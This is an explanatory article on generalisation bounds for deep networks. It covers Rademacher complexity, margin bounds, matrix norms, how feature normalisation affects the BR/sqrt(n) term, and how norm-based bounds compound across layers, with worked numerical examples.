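# Feature norms and weight norms in generalisation bounds for deep networks, and the effect of normalisation layers

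## Generalisation bounds, margins and matrix norms

A generalisation bound is a proven limit on how much a trained model's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. The limit holds with high probability over the random draw of the training set. Such bounds are older than deep learning. Peter Bartlett argued in 1996 that the size of a neural network's weights matters more for generalisation than the size of the network, and much of the later work has built on that idea.

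A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of learned weights and then usually applies a simple fixed function to every entry, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the layer's feature vector, and its Euclidean length is the feature norm. Many generalisation bounds grow with the maximum feature norm R and with the weight-norm budget B, a limit on the size of the weights. For a linear classifier on fixed features, the bound depends on them through the expression BR/√n, where n is the number of training examples. In a deep network such factors multiply across layers, and the resulting bound on the error rate often exceeds 100%. Normalisation layers rescale feature vectors by a statistic of the data, so they are an obvious candidate for lowering the bound.

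### Training error, test error and the gap

The training set consists of n labelled examples drawn independently from one distribution. The training error is the share of these examples that the model misclassifies, and the test error is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same distribution. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls these the empirical error and the population error. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. For example, a network with no training errors and a test error of 8% has a gap of 8 percentage points. A small gap does not show that a model is good, since guessing labels by coin flip also gives a gap of about zero.

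For a function that someone fixed before seeing the data, the gap is easy to control. The training error is then an average of n independent zeros and ones, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its expectation. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.7 percentage points. The same inequality justifies measuring a finished network on held-out examples. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, points out that a held-out estimate is about as tight as a bound can get but does not explain why the network generalises. This is why researchers are interested in bounds that use the training data alone.

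Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a trained network's error on its own training set, because the network depends on that set. Nagarajan explains this through unlucky samples, which every function has and on which its training error is misleadingly low. The inequality shows that these samples are rare for any fixed function, but not which samples they are. A procedure that memorises the training labels and guesses everywhere else will produce, from every sample, a function for which that sample is unlucky.

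The standard repair is a uniform bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most ε for every function in a class F simultaneously. Whichever member of F the training procedure picks, the limit applies to it. If F has N members, one can allow each a failure probability of δ/N and add these up, which gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A million functions cost surprisingly little. In the example above, ε rises from 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points.

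### Why the class comes before the data

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example of what goes wrong when the function class is chosen after seeing the data. The example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, and three observations in which the inputs 4, 8 and 11 are each mapped to themselves. Both the function x and the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit these observations. The function x belongs to the class of functions of the form ax + b, which has 361 members. The cubic belongs to the class of polynomials of degree at most three, which has 130,321 members, but it also belongs to the class of cubics of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which has only 361.

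The formula for ε gives both small classes the same value, but the bound does not apply to the second because its leading terms were taken from a function already fitted to the data. The probability statement holds only for a class chosen before seeing the data. Otherwise, one could always choose the class containing only the trained network and claim the 0.7 points.

A bound for all networks with weight norm at most B requires B to be fixed in advance, but the norm of the trained weights is known only after training. The solution is to prove a bound for each of a series of nested classes, with limits B = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and to allow the k-th class a failure probability of δ/(k(k+1)). These probabilities add up to δ, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and we can use the one for the smallest class that contains the trained network. The limit for that class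 is at most twice the true norm (for norms above 1), and ln(1/δ) grows by ln(k(k+1)). For the tenth class, where B = 512, the increase is 4.7, which is small in most norm-based bounds.

### Rademacher complexity

Counting functions is no use when the weights are real numbers and the class is infinite. Rademacher complexity replaces the count with a measure of how well the class can match random signs on the training inputs:

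$$\mathrm{Rad}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i f(x_i)\right].$$

Each σ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For each pattern of signs, we measure how well the best-matching function agrees with it, and then average over patterns.

Three inputs have eight possible sign patterns. Suppose the functions output only +1 or −1. If the class can produce all eight patterns, the best agreement is always 1, so the complexity is also 1. If the class contains only the two constant functions, it matches the two uniform patterns perfectly. On each of the other six, the better constant function gets two signs right and one wrong, for an agreement of (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The complexity is the average over all eight patterns, (2 × 1 + 6 × 1/3)/8 = 1/2.

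| Class on three points along a line | Patterns matched exactly | Rademacher complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One function | 1 of 8 | 0 |
| Two constant functions | 2 of 8 | 1/2 |
| Thresholds: −1 to the left of a cut, +1 to the right | 4 of 8 | 2/3 |
| Every labelling | 8 of 8 | 1 |

For functions with outputs ±1, the resulting uniform bound on the gap is the Rademacher complexity plus a small confidence term. A class that fits every pattern therefore gets a bound of at least 100%. Large networks with unrestricted weights form such a class. Nagarajan recounts a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The same kind of network that generalised well on the true labels also fitted the random ones with no training errors. To give a useful bound, the class must be smaller than the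 set of all functions the network can compute, and limiting the weights is one way to shrink it.

Ebtekar and colleagues recall that adding one fixed function to every member of a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged. For linear functions, a ball of weight vectors around any centre therefore has the same complexity as a ball of equal radius around zero, provided the centre was chosen before seeing the data. Small weights are thus not simple in themselves, since a class of weights far from zero can be equally simple.

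### The margin bound

A classifier usually computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is negative when the classifier is wrong. With two labels, +1 and −1, and a single score f(x), the margin is y·f(x), where y is the correct label.

To bring margins into the bound, one replaces the error count by a ramp. The ramp loss is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls in a straight line, and reaches 0 at a chosen threshold γ. It is never smaller than the error count and never larger than the share of points with margin below γ. Its slope is at most 1/γ, and by Talagrand's contraction lemma a slope of at most 1/γ multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 1/γ. For two classes the result, in the form given by IISc's *Lecture-13* from the Indian Institute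 of Science, is that with probability at least 1 − δ every f in F satisfies

$$\text{test error} \le \left(\text{share of training points with margin below } \gamma\right) + \frac{2}{\gamma}\mathrm{Rad}(F) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) use a version of the bound for any number of classes, in which the complexity of the ramp losses replaces the middle term.

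With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the confidence term is 2.2 percentage points, so the middle term makes these bounds huge for deep networks.

Raising the threshold γ reduces the second term but can increase the first. Suppose that Rad(F) is 0.1, that 2% of the training points have a margin below 1, and that 12% have a margin below 4. Then γ = 1 gives 2% + 20% = 22%, and γ = 4 gives 12% + 5% = 17%, before the confidence term. Choosing the better threshold afterwards again breaks the rule that choices must be fixed in advance. In the IISc notes, a grid of halving thresholds makes the choice valid, but it doubles the factor 2/γ to 4/γ, which is the larger loss, and adds a term of order √(ln ln(1/γ)/n).

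Margins are hard to interpret without accounting for the network's scale. Doubling the last weight matrix doubles every margin without changing any prediction, but the function class must then include weights twice as large, which doubles its complexity and leaves the ratio of margin to complexity unchanged. The normalised margin accounts for this by dividing the margin by a norm-based measure of the network's scale. When Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early deep image network, on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, the raw margins looked similar in the two cases, but the normalised margins were clearly smaller for the random labels.

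### Singular values and three matrix norms

A matrix stretches some directions more than others. It maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of that ellipsoid's half-axes. They are also the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{\top}A = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of AᵀA are 45 and 5, so the singular values of A are √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24. The matrix stretches vectors along (1, 1) by a factor of about 6.71 and vectors along (1, −1) by about 2.24.

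- The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 6.71.
- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries: √(9 + 16 + 25) = √50 ≈ 7.07. It also equals the square root of the sum of squared singular values.
- The (2,1) norm is the sum of the lengths of the columns: 5 + 5 = 10. Summing over rows gives 3 + √41 ≈ 9.40 instead. Bartlett and colleagues define the norm by columns but apply it to the transposed weight matrix, which amounts to the row version.

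The spectral, Frobenius and (2,1) norms of a 2-by-2 matrix are close, but the differences grow quickly with width. The identity matrix with 1,024 rows stretches nothing, so its spectral norm is 1, but its Frobenius norm is 32 and its (2,1) norm is 1,024. The choice of norm in a theorem can therefore change the bound for the same network by orders of magnitude.

### Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For multiplication by a matrix it is the spectral norm. For the ReLU it is 1. If f magnifies changes by at most L₁ and g by at most L₂, then

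$$\|g(f(x)) - g(f(x'))\| \le L_2\,\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L_2 L_1\,\|x - x'\|,$$

so the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. For a ReLU network this gives the product of the layers' spectral norms.

The product of the spectral norms can be far higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, one matrix may double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next may do the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but applying both leaves every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

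Lipschitz constants link limits on weight norms to Rademacher complexity. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) explains that the networks of a given architecture have no common Lipschitz constant if their weights can grow without limit. If the weight norms are bounded in advance, a common constant exists, and the Rademacher complexity is finite on bounded data.

### Tightness and ranking

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, call a bound vacuous if it allows an error of 100% or more, since every classifier satisfies such a bound. A loose bound is one far above the true error. A bound of 40% for a network whose test error is 5% is loose but not vacuous, because it still rules out errors above 40%. Reducing a bound from 3,000% to 300% does not improve the guarantee, because both values are vacuous, and it need not change the network's actual error.

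Generalisation bounds for deep networks have usually been vacuous. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, described almost all existing bounds as vacuous on then-current tasks. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Generalization Theory for Deep Learning*, the bounds rarely fall below 1 when real values are plugged in. Most exceptions come from methods other than multiplying norms.

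A vacuous bound may still rank networks correctly. If three networks have test errors of 5%, 10% and 20%, and a bound gives them 300%, 600% and 1,200%, the order is right even though a bound above 100% guarantees nothing. A bound of 25% for all three would limit each network's error but give no basis for choosing between them. Tightness and ranking therefore need separate tests. A common score for ranking is Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is the share of pairs that the bound and the true gap order the same way minus the share that they order oppositely.

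The evidence that norm-based bounds correctly rank networks by generalisation is mixed at best. In the AlexNet experiments of Bartlett and colleagues, both the product of spectral norms and the generalisation gap were higher for random labels than for true ones. Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on two image collections, varying seven settings such as depth, width and learning rate, and found that a bound built on the same product had a strong negative correlation with the generalisation gap. The second test is more demanding, and Jiang and colleagues warn that random labels change the task artificially, so success there may not carry over to ordinary comparisons between networks.

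Some norm-based measures also change greatly when the error hardly does. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a 50-layer network on pictures of clothing and tracked the path norm, which combines the products of weights along every route through the network. Replacing one standard optimiser with another, at the same learning rate, reduced the path norm from roughly 100,000 on small training sets to about 0.1, but barely changed the test error.

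Tight bounds also have ranking problems. Zhang and Louis found that the complexity term of one of the tightest known bounds, which requires compressing the network first, stayed almost flat as the training set grew. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 between one of its bounds and the test error on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. But the bound's uncertainty term reached that correlation only when it was estimated from validation images. When it was estimated from training images, the correlation was 0.79, about the same as for the training error alone.

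## The two terms in a linear classifier on fixed features

The weight-norm budget B and the maximum feature norm R appear in their simplest form when the classifier is linear. A feature map φ turns each input x into a feature vector φ(x), and the classifier computes the score w·φ(x), where w is a vector of learned weights. The two labels are +1 and −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of the score. The feature map can be a set of hand-designed measurements or the layers of a network trained earlier on other data, but it must be chosen without using the n training examples. The function class F contains every function x ↦ w·φ(x) with ‖w‖ ≤ B.

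### Deriving BR/√n

Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, a set of lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, bounds the complexity of this class in a few lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
n\,\mathrm{Rad}(F) &= \mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{\|w\|\le B} \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, w\cdot\phi(x_i) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{\|w\|\le B} w\cdot\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,\phi(x_i)\Big) \\
&= B\;\mathbb{E}_\sigma \Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,\phi(x_i)\Big\| \\
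&\le B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\sigma \Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,\phi(x_i)\Big\|^2} \\
&= B\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n \|\phi(x_i)\|^2}.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line follows from linearity. For the third, let s be the signed sum of the feature vectors. The largest inner product of s with any w of length at most B is B‖s‖, attained when w has length B and points along s. The fourth line follows from Jensen's inequality, since the average of a non-negative quantity is at most the square root of the average of its square. Expanding the square gives terms σᵢσⱼ φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ). When i ≠ j, the two signs are independent and their product averages to zero, so only the i = j terms remain, and these are the squared norms because σᵢ² = 1.

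Dividing by n gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}(F) \;\le\; \frac{B}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n \|\phi(x_i)\|^2} \;\le\; \frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

The last step replaces every feature norm with the largest one, R. The factor 1/√n appears because n vectors with random signs partly cancel, so their sum has a length of order √n rather than the order n it would have if they all pointed the same way.

Before R comes in, only Jensen's inequality loosens the bound, and the loss is small. If two training inputs have the same feature vector of length 1, the signed sum has length 2 or 0 with equal probability. Its average length is 1, while the formula gives √2. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the sum always has length √2 and the formula is exact. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, prove that a ratio of √2 is the worst case, so the expression with the summed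 squared norms is within that factor of the true complexity on every data set.

The number of features d does not appear in this bound. Sutherland's notes also derive a bound for the same class by covering it with a finite grid of functions. That bound has an extra factor of order √(d ln n), which is about 66 for 400 features and 50,000 examples.

The 2 in the margin bound's factor 2/γ comes from using a ghost sample, a second set of n examples from the same distribution. On average, the largest gap between training loss and expected loss in the class is at most the largest gap between the losses on the two samples. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples based on a coin toss doesn't change their joint distribution, but it gives each difference in loss a random sign. Separating the terms by sample leaves two sums with random signs, and each contributes one Rademacher complexity.

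### Average norm and maximum norm

The derivation first bounds the complexity by Br/√n, where r is the root-mean-square feature norm on the training set. This r is never larger than the maximum norm R. Many texts skip this step and, like the Oxford lecture notes *Rademacher Complexity. Examples*, state the result with the maximum norm. The notes also bound that norm by √d times the largest single entry. Feature vectors with many entries can easily have large norms. For example, a vector with 400 entries of size 1 has norm 20.

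One reason to use R is simplicity, and another is that some bounds need an assumption about unseen inputs. The margin bound in the IISc notes uses the complexity on the training inputs, so r is enough and new inputs may have arbitrarily large norms. A bound stated before the sample is drawn needs an assumption about the distribution. Sutherland either assumes that every input has a feature norm of at most R or assumes only that the expected squared norm is finite. The weaker assumption covers Gaussian features, whose norms have no finite bound R. For example, a vector of 64 independent standard normal features has a root-mean-square norm of 8.

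Knowing the expected squared norm also allows a smaller confidence term. Awasthi and colleagues give one equal to the term in Hoeffding's inequality. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, it is 0.7 percentage points instead of 2.2. The largest norm in the training set cannot replace the true maximum in such a bound, because a new input may have a larger norm.

### A worked example

Take B = 10, R = 20, a margin threshold of γ = 1 and n = 50,000. The complexity term of the margin bound is

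$$\frac{2BR}{\gamma\sqrt n} = \frac{2\cdot 10\cdot 20}{1\cdot 223.6} \approx 1.79.$$

This allows a gap of 179 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous. If the root-mean-square norm is 8, the sharper version of the term is about 0.72, and the bound is not vacuous as long as the confidence term and the share of training points with margins below 1 total less than 0.28.

The term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.1 at R = 20 requires √n = 4,000, or 16 million examples, which is 320 times as many. With a root-mean-square norm of 8 in place of R, it requires 2.56 million examples.

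A better proof could not remove the dependence on BR/γ. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) establishes how the bound for linear classifiers depends on the margin, up to a constant factor. The theorem assumes weights of length 1 and inputs of length at most 1, so in the example it applies to the rescaled margin θ = γ/(BR) = 1/200. If a fixed share of the training points has margins below the threshold, the best possible complexity term is of order 1/(θ√n), as in the Rademacher bound. If no training point does, the term improves to a constant times ln(eθ²n)/(θ²n). With 16 million examples this expression is 0.017, well below 0.1, although the theorem does not specify the constant. With 50,000 examples it is 0.98, so the faster rate is of little use. Grønlund and colleagues proved in 2020 that for some distributions the excess error is as large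 as these terms, up to a constant factor. A guarantee that holds for every distribution and uses only n, the margins and the two norms therefore cannot improve on them by more than a constant factor.

### Rescaling and outliers

If we halve every feature vector and leave w unchanged, R falls from 20 to 10. Every score also halves, so the points that had margins of at least 1 now have margins of at least 0.5. The term is 2·10·10/(0.5·223.6), which is again 1.79. Larsen and Schalburg remark that some dependence on the scale of the inputs is inevitable, since margins scale with it. Smaller feature norms therefore don't show that the bound is tighter unless the margins are also known.

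A single outlier can raise R without lowering the smallest margin. If all 50,000 feature vectors have length 8, the term is 0.72 in both versions. Stretching one correctly classified vector to length 200 multiplies its margin by 25, so the smallest margin does not fall. The maximum norm rises to 200, and the term with R rises to 17.9. The root-mean-square norm rises only to 8.05, and the term based on it stays at 0.72. A large value of the bound with R may therefore be due to one unusual image among the 50,000.

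### Dividing each feature vector by its own length

Halving all the features has no effect because it scales every example by the same factor, whereas dividing each feature vector φ(x) by its own length ‖φ(x)‖ can scale different examples by different factors. Assuming that no feature vector is zero, this division makes every feature norm 1. It also divides the score w·φ(x) by a positive number, which leaves its sign unchanged, so the predictions, the training error and the test error stay the same.

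This argument fails if the classifier has a bias term. For example, with w = (1, 0) and the score w·φ(x) − 2, the feature vector (3, 0) has a score of 1. Dividing the vector by its length gives (1, 0), which has a score of −1, so the prediction changes. Larsen and Schalburg mention the usual remedy of treating the bias as the weight of an extra feature. If that feature has the value 1 and we divide the extended vector (3, 0, 1) by its length √10, the score becomes 1/√10 and the prediction stays the same.

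For a bias-free classifier that makes no training errors, let γᵢ be the margin on example i and let γ be the smallest of these margins. After the division, the margin on example i is γᵢ/‖φ(xᵢ)‖, so the new smallest margin is

$$\hat\gamma = \min_i \frac{\gamma_i}{\|\phi(x_i)\|} \;\ge\; \min_i\frac{\gamma}{\|\phi(x_i)\|} \;=\; \frac{\gamma}{R},$$

where R is the largest feature norm in the training set. The maximum norm is now 1, and the complexity term satisfies

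$$\frac{2B}{\hat\gamma\sqrt n} \;\le\; \frac{2BR}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

Dividing each feature vector by its length therefore never makes the bound with R worse. The bound stays the same exactly when some training example has both the smallest margin and the largest feature norm, because only then is γᵢ/‖φ(xᵢ)‖ equal to γ/R. If all feature vectors have the same length, this condition always holds and the division does not improve the bound.

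The argument also works when some margins fall below the threshold. Every example with a margin of at least γ has a margin of at least γ/R after the division. At the threshold γ/R, the share of margin errors is therefore no larger than it was at γ before the division, and the complexity term is the same. Another threshold may give a better bound after the division. In both cases the threshold depends on the data, so the bound still needs the extra term for a grid of thresholds.

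The comparison is different for the sharper bound with the root-mean-square norm. Suppose n is 16 million, B is 10, and an eighth of the feature vectors have length 20 while the others have length 4. Then R is 20 and the root-mean-square norm is 8.

| Margins before the division | Term with R | Term with the root-mean-square norm | Term after the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short vectors 1, long vectors 5 | 10% | 4% | 2% |
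| All vectors 1 | 10% | 4% | 10% |

The division improves on both versions when the long vectors have proportionally larger margins. When all margins are 1, the division reduces the long vectors' margins to 1/20 and the term returns to 10%, which is worse than the 4% before the division. Treating the long vectors as margin errors does not help, because they make up 12.5% of the sample. The classifier and its test error are the same in every column of the table.

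Herbrich and Graepel, in *A PAC-Bayesian Margin Bound for Linear Classifiers*, reach the same per-example margin by a geometric route. They place all weight vectors of length 1 on a sphere. Each training example cuts the sphere into a part that classifies it correctly and a part that does not, and the position of the cut depends only on the direction of the feature vector. The quantity

$$\Gamma = \min_i \frac{\gamma_i}{\|w\|\,\|\phi(x_i)\|}$$

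determines how large a cap around w contains only classifiers without training errors. Their bound on the test error is

$$\frac{2}{n}\left(m \ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{1-\Gamma^2}} + 2\ln n + \ln\frac1\delta + 2\right),$$

where m is the smaller of the number of examples and the number of features. It assumes that some linear classifier labels every input correctly.

This bound depends only logarithmically on the margin, but it grows with the number of features. In the worked example, with ‖w‖ = 10, a feature vector of norm 20 and a margin of 1, Γ is 0.005. With 400 features the bound is about 18%, a tenth of the 179% from the norm-based formula. With at least as many features as examples, it exceeds 2,000%, and would be informative only if Γ were above roughly 0.9. Norm-based bounds are therefore most useful when there are very many features, and can be the worse choice when there are few.

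Herbrich and Graepel advise always normalising the feature vectors for a support vector machine (SVM). The SVM looks for the linear classifier whose smallest margin is largest, and this maximises Γ only if all feature vectors have the same length. They tested the advice on two small data sets, thyroid with 140 training examples and sonar with 124. The features were all products of the input variables up to a chosen degree p, so the feature vector of an input x has length (‖x‖² + 1)^(p/2). At degree 5, inputs of length 1 and 3 have feature vectors of length about 6 and 316. Over 100 random splits of each data set, normalising the features lowered the test error in almost all cases, by a statistically significant amount.

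The test error dropped because Herbrich and Graepel retrained the SVM on the normalised features, which produced a different classifier. The inequality for the bound does not explain the drop, because it compares two bounds for the same classifier, whose test error cannot change.

### Features learned on the same sample

In a standard SVM, the radius R of the data is constant. Do, Kalousis and Hilario point out in *Feature Weighting Using Margin and Radius Based Error Bound Optimization in SVMs* that the algorithm therefore ignores R, even though the error bound depends on both R and the margin. They add weights to the individual features so that training can reduce R. However, once training adjusts the features, the classifier no longer belongs to a class that was fixed before the data were seen.

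The formula can then fail badly, as in the following extreme case. Let u be a vector of length 1. After seeing the training set, define φ(xᵢ) = yᵢu for every training input, where yᵢ is its label, and φ(x) = u for every other input. The weight vector w = Bu has a margin of B on every training example, and R is 1. With γ = B, the complexity term is 2/√n, which is 0.9% for 50,000 examples. But the classifier predicts +1 for every new input, so it is wrong half the time if the two labels are equally common. Normalising the feature vectors would not prevent this, because they all have length 1 already.

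The derivation of BR/√n is correct for any single feature map φ, because it measures how well the weights w can match random signs while φ stays the same. If φ depends on the sample, the relevant class contains the linear functions on every feature map that training could have produced, and this class may match the signs perfectly. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2019) notes that standard bounds do not directly apply when the same sample determines both the representation and the predictor, as is common in deep learning. The same problem arises when a data normalisation is chosen using the training sample, but not when a fixed feature vector is divided by its own length, because the result then depends on no other example.

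When the features are learned, the simplest way to keep the formula valid is to learn them on one half of the data and the classifier on the other. The bound then holds with n/2 examples in place of n, which raises the complexity term by a factor of √2.

A similar bound holds when the learner chooses from a limited set of feature maps, and it grows slowly with the size of the set. *New Generalization Bounds for Learning Kernels* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) studies this for kernels, functions that compute the inner product of two feature vectors and so specify a feature map. The learner may use any weighted average of p kernels and choose the weights on the training sample. The complexity is then at most BR/√n times √(2e⌈ln p⌉), where the brackets mean rounding up. The extra factor is about 6.2 for a thousand kernels and 8.7 for a million. However, the p kernels must be fixed before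 the data are seen, and the hidden layers of a network can produce infinitely many feature maps.

Foster and colleagues take a different approach, which applies to feature maps that hardly depend on any single training example. If replacing one training example moves each feature vector by at most Δ, the confidence term for a linear classifier with the ramp loss is multiplied by 1 + 2BΔn/γ. In the worked example with δ = 0.01, a sensitivity of Δ = 1/n gives a factor of 21 and raises this term from 0.7 to 14 percentage points. With Δ = 0.001, the factor is 1,001 and the bound is vacuous. The complexity term also changes, because it must allow for feature maps trained on mixtures of the original sample and a second one. The theorem assumes this stability and does not prove it for neural networks.

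For a normalisation layer inside a network trained from scratch, the inequality between γ̂ and γ/R still holds, but neither side gives a valid bound on its own. Bounds for whole networks treat only the raw input as fixed. In *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*, Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues (2019) prove a bound for fully connected networks that includes the largest norm among the training inputs, multiplied by norms of the weight matrices in every layer.

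## How the terms multiply with depth

A bound for a whole network must account for every feature map that the permitted weights can produce. Bartlett and colleagues do this with a cover, a finite list of outputs on the training inputs such that the outputs of every network in the class are within ε of some entry. The logarithm of the list's length then replaces the ln N in the bound for a finite class. Colin Wei and Tengyu Ma later restated the argument as a general lemma in which each layer contributes the product of the norm of the features entering it, the size of its weights, and the Lipschitz constant of everything after it.

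### Three factors per layer

Let the network have L weight matrices, with a ReLU after each one except the last, and let no layer have more than h inputs or outputs. For layer i, with weight matrix Wᵢ:

- Rᵢ₋₁ is the largest norm of the feature vectors entering the layer, so R₀ is the largest norm of the raw inputs.
- sᵢ, fᵢ and bᵢ are the spectral, Frobenius and (2,1) norms of Wᵢ, the last one summed over rows.
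- κᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of all later layers together.

Start with one layer and hold the features entering it fixed. The layer's outputs are a weighted average of at most 2h² simple matrices, each of which involves one input feature, one output unit and a sign. Maurey's sparsification lemma shows that a plain average of only k of them, with repetitions allowed, comes within Rᵢ₋₁bᵢ√(n/k) of the true outputs, measured over all n examples together. There are at most (2h²)^k such averages. For an accuracy of εᵢ, the list therefore satisfies

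$$\ln(\text{length of list } i) \approx \frac{n\,R_{i-1}^2\,b_i^2}{\varepsilon_i^2}\,\ln(2h^2).$$

The later layers can magnify the error εᵢ by up to κᵢ, so the error at the output is at most the sum of the terms κᵢεᵢ. The list for the whole network has one entry for each combination of choices in the layers, so the lengths multiply and their logarithms add. Dividing the permitted error among the layers so as to make the list as short as possible gives, up to logarithmic factors,

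$$\mathrm{Rad}(F) \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big(R_{i-1}\,b_i\,\kappa_i\big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

For a single layer this is R₀b₁/√n, which has the same form as BR/√n.

A class defined by weight norms alone has no separate limits on Rᵢ₋₁ and κᵢ. But a layer can lengthen a vector at most by its spectral norm, so Rᵢ₋₁ is at most R₀ times the spectral norms before layer i, and κᵢ is at most the product of those after it. Together,

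$$R_{i-1}\,b_i\,\kappa_i \;\le\; R_0\left(\prod_{j=1}^{L}s_j\right)\frac{b_i}{s_i}.$$

The list must cover every network in the class, so measuring Rᵢ₋₁ in the trained network does not help at this point. Wei and Ma's own theorem avoids this problem.

In a ten-layer network where each layer has spectral norm 2 and the inputs have norm 1, the features entering the fourth layer can have norm 8, and the six layers after it can magnify an error by 64. For the ninth layer, these numbers are 256 and 2. The product is 512 in both cases, or 1,024 including the layer's own spectral norm.

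| Spectral norm of each layer | Product over ten layers | Examples needed for the same bound, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,024 | about 156,000 |
| 3 | 59,049 | about 518 million |

The last column assumes equal margins and equal ratios bᵢ/sᵢ. In practice, larger weights usually come with larger margins, and only the ratio of the product to the margin matters. No score can exceed R₀ times the product of the spectral norms, so no margin can exceed twice that amount. A large product is therefore harmless if the margins are close to this maximum. The bound becomes loose when they are far below it, as in the earlier example of two matrices of spectral norm 2 that undo each other's stretching. Ten layers alternating between these matrices have a spectral norm product of 1,024 but leave every vector with non-negative entries unchanged.

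### Four bounds in one notation

The classical norm-based bounds for deep networks all replace the BR of the linear classifier with R₀ times an expression C in the weight norms. Apart from constants, logarithms and the confidence term, they have the form

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; (\text{share of training points with margin below }\gamma) \;+\; \frac{R_0\,C}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, peel off the layers one at a time from the top. The last layer behaves like the linear classifier, so it contributes its norm times the length of a signed sum of feature vectors. Those vectors have passed through a ReLU, and removing the ReLU costs a factor of 2. The same step then applies to the layer below, until only the raw inputs remain. The result is

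$$C = 2^{L-1}\prod_{i=1}^{L} f_i.$$

The factor of 2 appears because the contraction lemma applies to a signed quantity z but not to its absolute value, so the proof bounds |z| using one term for z and another for −z. The width h does not appear, because the worst-case matrix has all of its Frobenius norm in the weights of a single hidden unit.

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) noted that the repeated doubling might be loose. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, then removed most of it by applying an exponential function before the peeling and a logarithm afterwards. The doublings now accumulate inside the logarithm, where 2ᴸ becomes L ln 2. If M is the product of the Frobenius norms, then for every λ > 0,

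$$n\,\mathrm{Rad}(F) \;\le\; \frac{L\ln 2}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda M^2 n R_0^2}{2} + M R_0\sqrt n .$$

The best choice of λ gives

$$C = \left(1+\sqrt{2L\ln 2}\right)\prod_{i=1}^{L} f_i.$$

For ten layers, the factor in front of the product falls from 512 to 4.7.

The covering argument of Bartlett and colleagues leads to

$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{L} s_i\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

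Here only the spectral norms multiply, and the layers' (2,1) norms enter through a sum. The theorem also allows a reference matrix for each layer, chosen before seeing the data, so that bᵢ measures the layer's distance from that reference. For a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, the identity matrix is a natural reference. This can shrink the sum, but the product still uses the spectral norms of the full matrices.

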